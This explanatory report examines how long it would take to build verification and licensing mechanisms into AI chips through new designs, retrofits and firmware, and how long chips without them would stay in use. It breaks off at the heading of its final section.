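# How long it takes to put verification mechanisms into AI chips: new designs, retrofits and firmware updates

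## What are hardware-enabled mechanisms, and where in a machine can they be added?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to AI chips that verify or enforce compliance with rules about where a chip is or how its owner uses it. A mechanism might show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still in or near Malaysia, report how much computation went into training a model, or stop a chip from working once its permission to operate expires. Researchers propose them mainly to enforce US export controls on AI chips and to check compliance with future international agreements.

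One reason to regulate AI through hardware is that chips are physical objects whose supply is controlled by a handful of companies, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave nearly all other computing alone. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed that under existing controls neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export.

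How quickly anyone could put such mechanisms in place depends a great deal on which part of the machine has to change.

### From die to rack

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. The die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it hold the data in use, including the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The die and memory sit on a circuit board.

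Nvidia's NVL72 system, a rack of 72 GPUs, shows how the larger pieces fit together. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe it in *Part II* of a series on "flexHEG", a design that pairs a small auditable processor with a tamper-protected casing. Each tray in the rack is a server with two boards, and each board carries two GPUs, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that manages them, and two network cards. Nine switches connect all the GPUs in the rack over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, while the network cards connect the rack to other racks. Another small computer, the baseboard management controller, supervises the hardware over its own network. Frontier training, the training of the most capable current models, spreads one job over thousands of GPUs, and Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3.

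A mechanism could sit in almost any of these parts, but each receives different information. A processor on the die has direct access to the chip's state. A network card handles traffic between servers and can also read the GPU's memory. The management controller already reads power use, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

### Signed code and signed statements

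Firmware is the code that runs on a device itself, beneath the operating system and the user's programs. In a server, the GPU, the network card and the management controller each run their own firmware.

Secure boot checks that code at start-up. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private cryptographic key, and the device runs only code whose signature matches. On iPhones, a security module called the Secure Enclave ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which also helps to keep unauthorised apps off the phone. With rollback protection, the device also keeps a version number in secure memory and will not load older firmware, so an owner cannot go back to a release that has a known flaw or lacks the mechanism.

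Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. The device measures the firmware it has loaded and signs the result with its own private key, and an outside party checks the signature against a public key on record. Attestation is reliable only if the private key stays inside the device, because an owner who copied it could issue the statements from another machine.

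Many attestation schemes run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which a processor isolates code and data and can attest to them. Nvidia's H100 GPU, a data-centre chip that predates the NVL72, already has one. Cloud companies use the feature to assure customers that nobody else can see their work. A governance mechanism, however, has to guard against the person with physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers did not design existing trusted execution environments for that threat.

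### What the mechanisms are for

Location verification checks where a chip is. In the usual proposal, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres. Using several landmarks narrows the area. An owner can delay a reply, but that only increases the maximum distance. Tighter estimates rely on assumptions about ordinary internet routes, which O'Gara and colleagues warn an owner could exploit by renting a private fibre line to make a chip look closer than it is.

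Under offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable licence that covers a set amount of computation or time. A meter on the chip counts down this amount, and the chip slows or stops when the licence runs out. Each licence carries the provider's signature, the chip's identity number and a serial number that must rise with every renewal, so that an owner cannot forge a licence, share it between chips or use it twice. CNAS stresses that offline licensing need not give anyone the power to switch a chip off at will.

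Workload verification checks what a chip has computed. Its simplest form is a trustworthy count of operations, which matters for laws with reporting thresholds, such as the EU's AI Act. More ambitious versions would distinguish AI training from other work, or confirm that a developer kept certain data out of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But these counters are meant to help programmers tune their code, and users can reset them, so they would need protection before a regulator could rely on them.

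Limits on connections between chips are meant to restrict cluster size, on the reasoning that frontier training needs very many accelerators with fast links between them. A designer could allow fast communication only within a fixed set of chips, or give each chip an adjustable cap on how many others it can connect to. These limits are weakest at the boundary between clusters, where a few compromised devices could pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

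Off-switches are similar to licensing, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the check into thousands of small security circuits placed among the chip's computing circuits. Each security circuit generates a one-time number and stops enabling the logic around it unless an authoriser returns a licence valid for that number. The logic has to be off by default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

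### Past use and future use

Some of these mechanisms provide evidence about what has happened, while others, such as licences and off-switches, act on the chip itself to constrain what can happen next. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) define verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has broken the export controls. They say that their methods, which include timed location checks, detect violations and leave enforcement to investigators and courts.

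Verifying past use and enforcing promises about future use need different physical protection. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident casing is enough to verify past use, because interference leaves traces and an owner who opened many devices could not expect to hide it. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive casing, which disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rule or extract the keys. Otherwise the owner could keep the promise until it became inconvenient, then break open the casing and use the accelerator without obeying the rule.

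Verification can also give control over a chip if the chip's continued operation depends on it. Suppose a chip needs periodic licences, and the licensing body issues them only after auditors have seen evidence of permitted use. A developer who stops supplying that evidence eventually can no longer use the chip.

### Four ways to modify an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne sort the possible changes into integrated hardware, retrofitted hardware, firmware and software.

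An integrated mechanism is part of the chip or its circuit board from the start. The designer has to add circuits to each type of accelerator before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, so chips that already exist can't be given an integrated mechanism. The work takes substantial help from the company that owns the design, which may be reluctant to share proprietary technology with outsiders. But signals that never leave the die are much harder to intercept or alter, and nobody can divert chips from the supply chain before the mechanism is added. The off-switch with its thousands of scattered circuits has to be integrated.

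Retrofits change the server around the chip. A technician might plug a monitoring device into a spare expansion slot, or replace the network card or management controller with a version that carries the mechanism. Third parties could build such parts, and Amazon already fits network cards from a different manufacturer in its NVL72 systems, so the swap is ordinary engineering. However, the data-centre operator has to open its servers, and the chip designer may still need to be involved, because Nvidia's current confidential-computing mode blocks outside devices from reading GPU memory directly. Parts added later are also easier to remove than those built in.

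A firmware change updates the code on existing processors and leaves the hardware as it is. One candidate is a version of offline licensing under which current accelerators would need occasional authorisation. With secure boot, a device runs only code that the holder of the signing key has approved, so a firmware change needs that holder's cooperation. For the GPU's own firmware, the holder is the GPU's designer. Other companies make some of the other components, so a mechanism on a network card might need only the network-card company's cooperation. Somebody must also install the update. Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to old firmware after updating, but it doesn't make the owner update in the first place.

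Software is the easiest of the four for outsiders to write. It runs on the CPUs that manage the accelerators, and a trusted execution environment provides evidence that the right program ran. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on recording model training this way when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The developer has to run the software and share logs or certificates with an auditor. Because the developer can still run something else on the same chips, this approach can verify past use but cannot control future use.

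Authors differ on which mechanisms count as "hardware-enabled". O'Gara and colleagues include those that need only a firmware or driver update, provided they use security features already in the hardware. This broader definition is more useful for questions of timing, because limiting the term to mechanisms that require new chips would make every mechanism slow by definition.

### Who is trying to defeat it

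Whether a route is good enough depends on the attacker. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, distinguishes three settings. It uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

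Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary, which would limit any cheating to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers. They cite Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as a precedent. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it might have hundreds of specialists. If that state openly renounces the treaty, it could assign thousands of experts to find a way to disable the mechanism on all its chips. Tamper-evident seals would then be much less useful, because they deter only owners who fear what an inspector will report.

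### Three clocks

"How long would it take?" runs together three questions with different answers.

The development clock measures the time it takes to design a mechanism, build it and test it until it can withstand the attackers it will face. The same function therefore takes longer to develop for an openly adversarial setting than for a minimally adversarial one. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates location tracking as feasible in the near term when software measures the delays, but as needing further research when the hardware must strongly resist tampering.

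Delivery time is the time between having a working mechanism and having devices that carry it. For an integrated mechanism, it includes manufacturing and shipping the devices. For a retrofit, it includes making the parts and fitting them server by server. For firmware, it includes signing, distributing and installing the update.

The coverage clock measures the time until the mechanism reaches enough of the world's AI computing power to matter. When chips with the mechanism first ship, most of the installed base (all AI chips in use) will be legacy chips made without it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the pool of legacy chips keeps growing as long as development continues. How much coverage is enough depends on the rule. A condition on exports to one country needs to cover only the chips that go there, whereas a limit on frontier training fails if the chips without the mechanism are enough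 to train a frontier model.

The timelines for firmware and new hardware can overlap. CNAS proposes a staged rollout in which exported chips get early licensing firmware while engineers work on tamper-evident devices and then on hardened new generations of chips. It also points out that a mechanism can stay unused in a chip until a government needs it, so delivery can begin before anyone has agreed on the rules.

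The biggest advantage of a fast update over a new design could be that it covers chips already in use, if those chips can accept it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that location checks and offline licensing do not exist on current hardware, that they cannot be added to chips that lack certain firmware, and that the resulting gap lasts for the useful life of those chips. For location checks, this seems too sweeping a claim about all current hardware, since Avellar and Grunewald base their version on attestation features that some current chips already have. The claim does hold for chips without such features. As methods for training across mixed hardware improve, an evader could combine these old, untracked chips with new, tracked ones and push a training run past a legal threshold without the regulator noticing.

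## How long does it take to build a mechanism into a new chip?

Building a mechanism into the die probably takes two to three years from the decision to the first large shipments, unless the design team can add a small, finished block at the right moment. Adding a small component to the circuit board may take only months. Both figures are estimates based on product launches, conversations with people in the industry and occasional public mishaps, because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules.

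### From specification to volume production

Levine's *The Die is Cast* divides chip-making into design, fabrication, and assembly and testing, with hundreds of steps in total. Design begins with a specification of the chip's functions, power use, size and timing. Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language, code that describes circuits. Software converts this code into a network of logic gates, and then into a layout with a position for every transistor and wire. Meanwhile, verification engineers simulate the design and look for errors. They have to be thorough because a company can patch faulty software after release but usually has to replace a faulty circuit.

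After tape-out, the layout becomes a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The factory builds the transistors on a silicon wafer, then adds the metal wiring, which can have 20 or more layers. It tests the wafer and cuts it into dies. Packaging then joins each die to its high-bandwidth memory and to the wiring and cooling parts around it. After more tests, the manufacturer sorts the finished chips by performance.

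As rules of thumb for a large chip on an advanced process, and not as figures from Nvidia, the stages take roughly this long:

| Stage | Rough duration | Can designers still add a security block? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3–6 months | Yes |
| Logic design | 6–12 months | Yes, most easily if the block already exists |
| Verification | 9–18 months, mostly alongside logic design and layout | Late on, only a small block with its own tests behind it |
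| Layout, ending in tape-out | 6–9 months | Only by redoing finished work |
| Mask making | 1–2 months | No |
| Wafer fabrication | 3–5 months | No |
| Packaging with memory | 1–2 months | No |
| Testing of first samples | 2–6 months | No |
| Correction, if needed | 3–6 months | No, only small repairs |
| Volume production | 4–7 months to the first large batches | No |

Because the early stages overlap, tape-out comes perhaps one and a half to two years after the start. Large shipments begin about a year after that, because the first wafers yield only samples and the wafers for volume production then have to go through the same factory steps.

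Tape-out is the absolute deadline for a new security block, but the practical deadline comes months earlier. A block that meters or halts computation needs space, power, a clock signal and connections to the logic it controls. Adding it moves other circuits, which can upset signal timing that engineers have already checked, so they have to redo part of the verification and layout. After tape-out, designers can sometimes fix an error by changing only the wiring masks to reconnect existing transistors, but they can't add thousands of new gates that way.

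### How fast a small correction can go

Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a rare public example of how long the last part of the cycle takes. Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and planned to ship it in the second quarter, according to TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024). The chips worked, but a design flaw lowered the yield, the share of chips that come out usable. Nvidia changed the GPU's mask to correct the flaw. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told analysts that this required no functional changes.

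A report that August put the delivery delay at about three months, according to Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip*. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* described the fix as months old and the corrected chips as about to enter mass production. Nvidia acknowledged that, in the meantime, it had to produce "low-yielding Blackwell material" to meet demand, which reduced its profit margin (TechPowerUp, 2024).

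Deliveries slipped by about three months, even though conditions were nearly ideal for a quick correction. The design was complete, customers already had samples, TSMC was helping and Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales waiting. The correction may have taken longer than the delay, since Nvidia could have started work on the flaw some time before the press heard of it.

A security block that stops unlicensed computation changes what the chip does, so the chip has to go back through logic design, verification and layout before anyone makes new masks. Three months is therefore best treated as the minimum for changing the silicon, and a new mechanism would take much longer.

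### Which Nvidia generation could a new requirement still reach?

A new requirement can take more than a year to reach new chips, even though Nvidia releases new data-centre chips almost every year, because design generations overlap. If each design takes three years and a company starts one every year, it can launch a chip every year while two more are still in progress. Engineers will have settled most of the next chip's design long before its launch.

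Rubin, Blackwell's successor, began shipping in August 2026. It generated nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Feynman should follow in 2028. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the roadmap was on track.

Supply-chain reports suggest that work on Feynman is already well under way. *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构*, a report carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in August 2026, said Nvidia was rapidly shifting research and supply resources to Feynman for a launch in the second half of 2028, just as Rubin production was ramping up. It also said TSMC planned enough capacity to stack dies on 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from an earlier target of 20,000 by the end of 2026, partly because of Feynman. In *Nvidia durmuyor*, the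 Turkish technology site DonanımHaber also expects stacked dies and TSMC's new A16 manufacturing process, but notes that neither company has confirmed this.

A requirement issued in late 2026 comes too late for Rubin's die. By a rough rule-of-thumb estimate, Feynman would tape out around the second half of 2027 if large shipments begin in the second half of 2028. Layout takes six to nine months before tape-out, so the logic should be nearly complete in the first half of 2027. That would give Nvidia a few months to add a block. It could probably add a small one that already exists and has passed its own tests, if it were willing to cooperate and treated the work as urgent. A mechanism that hasn't been invented yet would miss Feynman and have to wait for a later variant or the next generation, in 2029 at the earliest.

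The move to stacked dies could make it harder or easier to add a mechanism. A team already taking on a new process and new packaging has good reason to refuse late additions, but a package with several dies offers more places to put a security block.

Variants released between the main generations offer extra chances to add a mechanism, but none looks very useful for a requirement issued now. Nvidia announced one such variant, Rubin CPX, in 2025 with ordinary graphics memory. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo now expects it in the first quarter of 2027 with high-bandwidth memory instead. According to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026), that change would require an entirely new chip design. If both are right, the new design must already be at or past tape-out.

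Nvidia also plans a chip called Rubin HPC for 2028, the same year as Feynman. Nvidia has announced its core count and chip-to-chip link generation (TechRadar, *Nvidia finally reveals new Rubin GPU with almost 3X more CUDA cores*), so the specification stage is presumably over. The chip is meant for scientific simulation, so a mechanism found only in it would miss most AI training.

AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei also design AI accelerators, each on its own schedule. A rule that covered only Nvidia's next generation would leave developers free to train on the other companies' chips.

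### What the published estimates rest on

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding changes to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. They call the estimate rough, and it rests on little evidence. Nvidia does not publicise its timelines, but "some sources" say that major architectural changes take three years from design to rollout. The estimate counts from when the manufacturer begins active work, so it excludes time spent on legislation or negotiation. Including the years that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development, their total is 3.7–7.9 years.

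An informal estimate from 2026, based on personal experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, is that any change to the die takes more than two years. The estimate assumes similar timelines across companies because they all manufacture at TSMC. On this estimate, Feynman is the earliest generation that could include the change, and only if the know-how exists and Nvidia could accommodate the change immediately. Rubin had not shipped when the estimate was made, so there is now less time to get a change into Feynman.

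Both estimates are informed judgements rather than measurements from a set of chip projects. They are also less independent than they look, since both rely on what people in the industry say privately. They agree reasonably well on a single new design, and two to three years fits the stages of the chip development cycle. One year, the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range, is hard to believe for *all* leading designs. Masks, fabrication, packaging, testing and volume production together take about a year, so every designer would need to have the mechanism in a nearly finished layout at the start. Four years seems more realistic if some designers have just taped out a chip and have to wait for their next one.

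If the chip companies began work in late 2026 and took the estimated one to four years, integrated hardware would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Integrated hardware could meet that date only if the work took about one year.

### A quicker change to the board

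An integrated mechanism can also sit on the circuit board next to the die. Adding a microcontroller, a small self-contained processor, to a board would take a few months, according to the same informal 2026 estimate. The die doesn't change, and the board's designer can order an existing part.

Other board changes are slower. Changing the memory configuration, for example, depends on memory supply, which is tight and inflexible. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, and that the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. A company adding a mechanism that needed more or different memory would have to compete for that supply.

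One proposal is for the added microcontroller to monitor the weights on their way to the die. It would hash each set of weights into a short fingerprint and record it. Training changes the weights constantly, so a huge number of different fingerprints would suggest training, while a few thousand would suggest that the chip was only running finished models. A modern network card can handle 800 gigabits per second, which is probably too much for a small controller to read in full. The controller would have to take samples, and an owner might learn to hide training between them. It also couldn't detect changes to weights that stay inside the die and its memory without crossing the board.

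Board changes could therefore be ready for Feynman with time to spare, and perhaps for later batches of Rubin systems. A mechanism on the board is somewhat less secure than one on the die.

### Three proposals that need new silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes an off-switch made of thousands of small security circuits scattered through the chip. The design exists only on paper, but its size is not much of an obstacle to building it. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the digital signature on a licence. Ten thousand circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

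The paper calls adding the circuits "standard procedure", because modern chips already contain many blocks from outside suppliers. This is true of a single block, but it understates the work of integrating them all. A conventional security block sits in one corner of the chip, whereas the off-switch needs thousands of blocks in circuits the chip cannot work without, such as those that add numbers or route data. The paper suggests placing them where signals have time to spare, so that they don't slow the chip. Auditors would then have to check the layout to make sure no useful path avoids the blocks. A mistake in the shared design could also disable chips whose owners have valid licences, so a chip company would want to test it very thoroughly before accepting it.

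The main design hardwires the public key used to check licences into the circuit, so that nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture. Governments would therefore have to agree before tape-out on who issues licences, or at least on who holds the matching private key. Changing the key later would require new masks. The paper also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a stolen key. With hardwired keys, each batch would need its own version of at least one mask.

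Hardware throttling is slightly further along, having reached simulation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip's AI work by degrees when there is reason to distrust the model running on it. Ma and Forzani looked for controls that a GPU company could add cheaply, and chose four in the chip's memory system. Three reduce the size, speed or output rate of the L2 cache, an on-die data store shared by all the computing cores. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside the cores.

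The simulations modelled an Nvidia A100, a GPU two generations older than Blackwell. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its usable size slowed the main calculation in reading a prompt by 80%, but slowed the one in generating a reply by only 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the generating calculation by 80% and the reading calculation by 3%. A regulator who wanted to slow both would need more than one control. Most of the non-AI programs tested slowed much less than the AI calculations.

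Ma and Forzani chose the controls partly to shorten design and verification. For example, Intel processors can already close off parts of a cache, and the GPU version would work similarly. Each control needs at most about 10,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit. They rejected finer control of the computing units because it would require redesigning how the cores schedule their work. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle. The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but it is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, so the paper appears to use the wrong unit. Either delay is short enough for the purpose.

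Their work does not cover the trigger that decides when to throttle. The signal could come from a classifier on the chip, which depends on progress in understanding AI models. It could also come from an outside authority, but then the chip would have to check a digital signature, which requires a security block much like the ones in the licensing schemes. The throttling circuits would add little to a chip's development time, but the trigger might add much more. Nobody has yet demonstrated the circuits and trigger together in a fabricated chip.

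In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed limiting fast communication to a "fixed set" of chips, so that an owner couldn't join many small groups into a frontier training cluster. A robust version would presumably need circuits in the chip's high-speed connections to check the identity of the chip at the other end. When the masks are made, nobody knows yet which chips will be grouped together, so somebody would have to write the group's identities into locked memory during assembly. Governments could therefore decide the permitted group size after tape-out, provided that the design allowed for it. The proposal still needs detailed engineering before a chip company could schedule it.

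### What ready-made security blocks save

Chip designers routinely license finished blocks from other companies, and some of these end up in tens of billions of chips a year. According to Levine, a supplier can deliver a block as logic code, which the customer lays out with the rest of the chip, or as a finished layout, which the customer puts in place whole. In both cases, the supplier has already done most of the block's design and verification.

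OpenTitan and Caliptra are security blocks of this kind, and anyone can inspect their designs. Each is a "root of trust", a small protected processor that supports secure boot and attestation. Chip designers can use one of these instead of inventing their own. Caliptra is meant specifically for data-centre chips.

Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor, the auditable part of their flexHEG system, has to do more than a root of trust. It needs access to the accelerator's data, a reliable clock, defences against manipulated voltages and enough memory to hold months of logs. Ideally it could also recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that assessing existing processors would take 2–4 person-years and designing a new block 10–40 person-years. They recommend first surveying open designs, such as OpenTitan, that could serve as a foundation.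 A team of ten would need one to four years to design the new block if the work divided evenly, but it rarely does. They also want testers to attack a manufactured version before general use, so the block would have to be fabricated before it goes into an AI chip.

A ready-made block can save much of this time, but the GPU designer still has to connect it, verify the whole chip, and wait for masks, wafers and packaging. Levine points out that blocks from outside suppliers are also difficult to check for hidden functions, because the buyer has no trusted reference copy to compare them with. Open designs make this easier, because inspectors can compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

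Designers could also keep the block off the main die. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting it in a chiplet (a small separate die inside the same package) or in a processor in the high-bandwidth memory. All leading accelerators use this kind of memory and few companies make it, so one new memory design might reach several companies' chips at once, whereas a block on the GPU die has to go into each design separately. But current memory has little or no programmable processing, so the memory option depends on products that the memory companies are still developing.

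For Feynman, the most realistic request is probably for a general-purpose security block that is well connected to the rest of the chip and has rules that authorised parties can update later. A block with one fixed rule would need an international agreement first, and the design team can't delay the layout until negotiations finish.

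## How long do chips without the mechanism stay in use?

After the first chip with a built-in mechanism ships, a developer who wants to avoid the mechanism can keep training on older chips until they are too far behind newer ones to be competitive. Petrie and Aarne estimate this displacement time at 2.7–3.9 years from the launch of the new generation. Most of the older chips will still work by then, but companies will have added so much new computing power that the older chips will matter little at the frontier.

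### The data behind the estimate

The range draws on an analysis of Nvidia's chips by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI combined Nvidia's data-centre revenue with a dataset of known AI clusters, which gave the number and type of GPUs that came into use in each period. The known clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the spending on chips, so the researchers scaled up the chip counts, assuming that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips. They then multiplied the number of each type of chip by its speed and subtracted chips that had probably failed.

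By this estimate, the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and the end of 2024 (90% confidence interval 2.2–2.5). At that pace, a chip generation supplies less than half of the total about four years after its introduction. Petrie and Aarne instead count from the launch of the generation's successor, and they don't say how small the old chips' share must be before those chips stop being useful.

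The published range fits a cutoff of roughly 5–10% in Epoch AI's quarterly figures, although this is based on only one completed transition. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, first appears in the figures in the second quarter of 2020. Older chips fell below 10% of Nvidia's computing power three years later, and below 5% after three and three-quarter years.

### How growth dilutes the old chips

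A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose the installed base doubles every *d* months, every new chip has the mechanism and no old chip fails. If *S* is the computing power installed at launch, the total after *t* months is *S* × 2^(t/d), while the legacy part is still *S*. Dividing the legacy part by the total gives:

legacy share = 2^(-t/d)

For the share to reach 10%, the total has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. Reaching 5% takes about 4.3.

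The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. Nvidia's 2.3-fold annual growth means a doubling every 10 months. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity across all the major designers had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling every 7 months. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every 9 months. That last figure is for sales, not the installed base, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate.

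| Yearly growth of installed base | Doubling time | Legacy share reaches 10% | Legacy share reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 7 months | 23 months | 30 months |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 30 months | 39 months |
| 2.3× | 10 months | 33 months | 43 months |
| 1.5× | 20 months | 66 months | 86 months |

The formula fits the one newer transition in Epoch AI's Nvidia data. Hopper, the generation after Ampere, first appears in early 2023. Twenty-one months later, older chips still supplied 23% of Nvidia's computing power, the share the formula gives for a 10-month doubling time.

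However, how quickly the legacy share falls depends on growth after the compliant chip launches, which nobody can measure yet. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A slowdown would make the legacy share fall much more slowly. If the installed base had been doubling every 10 months and sales then stayed flat from the day of launch, the legacy share would take nearly 11 years to fall to 10%, unless old chips failed first.

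Legacy chips' share of capacity also depends on how capacity is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models through long tasks with many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agentic measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. If agentic capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, legacy chips would fall to 10% of it in about 18 months.

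### Old designs that stay in production

Production of the old generation overlaps with the new one, whereas the model assumes that it stops on launch day. Nvidia's H100 was shipping by October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that the company sold about 193,000 of the older A100 in 2023, plus 93,000 of a version made for China. The H100 and the closely related H200 also kept selling after their successor, Blackwell, arrived. Blackwell supplied about 70% of sales by the time Nvidia called the transition "nearly complete". According to Epoch AI, H100 and H200 sales rose again in the following quarter, then fell to about 1% of spending on AI chips by the last quarter of 2025.

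These late sales enlarge the legacy stock. The total computing power of Volta chips grew by about another 40% after the next generation, Ampere, first appeared. If the computing power of all chips in use doubles every 10 months, growth of that size delays the fall in the legacy share by about five months. If half of all new capacity lacked the mechanism for a year after launch, the delay would be about seven months, and the legacy share would fall to 10% after 40 months instead of 33.

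A supplier that never adopts the mechanism is a more serious problem, because it keeps the uncovered share of computing power from ever falling to zero. If 10% of new capacity always comes without the mechanism, the uncovered share can approach 10% but never go below it. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of total computing power, so a mechanism found only in its chips would leave close to 40% uncovered for as long as Nvidia's share stayed the same.

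The wording of a rule therefore matters. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay, distinguishes a ban on producing chips without the mechanism from a ban on developing new designs without it. Under a development ban, companies could keep selling old designs until customers stopped buying them. According to the essay, this is the cheapest option but would probably be very slow on its own.

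### Adding the design time

Adding the displacement time to the 1–4 years for design gives Petrie and Aarne's total of 3.7–7.9 years.

The sum holds only if every leading designer takes part, production of old chips ends soon after launch and growth doesn't slow. It also counts displacement as starting only after design ends, but the two can overlap. If one company finishes two years before another, its compliant chips start diluting the installed base while the slower company is still selling old ones. Both ends of the range are extreme cases, because 3.7 years requires both the fastest design and the fastest displacement, and 7.9 years requires the slowest of both.

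If a new design takes two to three years, growth continues at recent rates and the cutoff is 5–10%, the total is roughly four and a half to six and a half years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates 6–12 years, partly because it assumes a mechanism that can withstand attacks by states, which it estimates would take 3–7 years to develop.

### A small share can still be a lot of computing power

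The old chips' share of computing power can fall without any drop in the amount of computing they can do. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, Ampere's share of Nvidia's computing power fell from 87% to 21%, but the computing power of the Ampere chips rose by about 10%. In the model, when the legacy share reaches 10%, the world's total computing power is ten times what it was at launch, while legacy computing power is unchanged.

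The world's AI chips already have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, whose data The Decoder dates to January 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed, around 2,900 H100s could reach the EU threshold in 100 days. This is about 0.02% of the January 2026 stock, and the stock will be several times larger when the first compliant chip ships.

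Legacy chips stay in use until they fail or their owners retire them. Epoch AI cites estimates of how long that takes ranging from 3 to more than 9 years. At the short end, Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. At the long end, Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per GPU every nine years. Many of these failures may have been repairable, so both figures are lower bounds on a chip's life.

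Epoch AI assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of one and a half years. If computing power doubles every 10 months before launch, the quantity of legacy computing power would halve about four years after launch and fall to a tenth after a little over six. Its share of total computing power would fall to a tenth in less than three years. Actual lifetimes could well be longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls chip lifetimes "a matter of controversy" and says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

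Better algorithms let the same chips do more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only a factor of two. Most of the rest presumably came from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. Training has not become cheaper nearly as fast, but if the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, legacy chips could after four years produce results that would have needed sixteen times as many chips at launch.

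### Is it enough to govern new chips?

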